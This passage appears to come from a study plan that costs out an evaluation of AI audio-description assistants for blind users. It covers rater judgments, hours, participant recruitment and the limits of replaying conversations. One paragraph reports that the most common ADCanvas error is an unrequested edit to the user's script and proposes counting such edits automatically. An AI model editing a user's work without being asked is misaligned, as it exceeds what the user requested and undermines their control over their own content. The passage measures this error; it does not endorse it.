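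Each two-minute clip also needs a draft from each model. A draft has about seven descriptions at the rate professionals work. The table uses an assumed figure of ten needed facts per clip.

| What the raters judge | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Answers to 500 visual questions from 3 models | 1,500 |
| Descriptions in 300 drafts, checked for false claims | 2,100 |
| Needed facts, checked against 300 drafts | 3,000 |
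| Second opinions on a fifth of the above | 1,320 |
| Total | 7,920 |

At one minute each, the 7,920 judgments for three models would take 132 hours. Listing the facts for every clip would add about 64 hours if each list takes as long as a novice needs to describe the clip from scratch. A fourth model would add 2,640 judgments but no new lists.

The most common ADCanvas error, an unrequested edit to the script, would take almost no effort to measure. None of the 500 visual questions includes a request to change the script, so software can compare the script before and after each reply and count the edits.

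Collecting the questions may be harder than rating the answers. At the rate of the ADCanvas sessions, collecting 500 visual questions would take 88 participants. At the rate of ViDscribe, it would take about 60 people, each using the tool for a week. A smaller group could use the tool for longer, but the results would depend more on the habits of a few people.

Replaying a conversation also has a weakness that more data won't fix. After the first request, another model has to continue from the original model's replies and the user's responses to them, which might help or hurt its performance. The researchers should therefore report results for opening requests separately. A replay also can't show what people would have asked next if they had received a different answer.

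A team with existing logs could start with a much smaller study. Sending 68 visual questions to three models and having two people rate each answer would take 408 judgments, or about seven hours. If two models disagreed on 14% of the questions, the team could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more between them. The team could still check whether the other models give the same four false answers.
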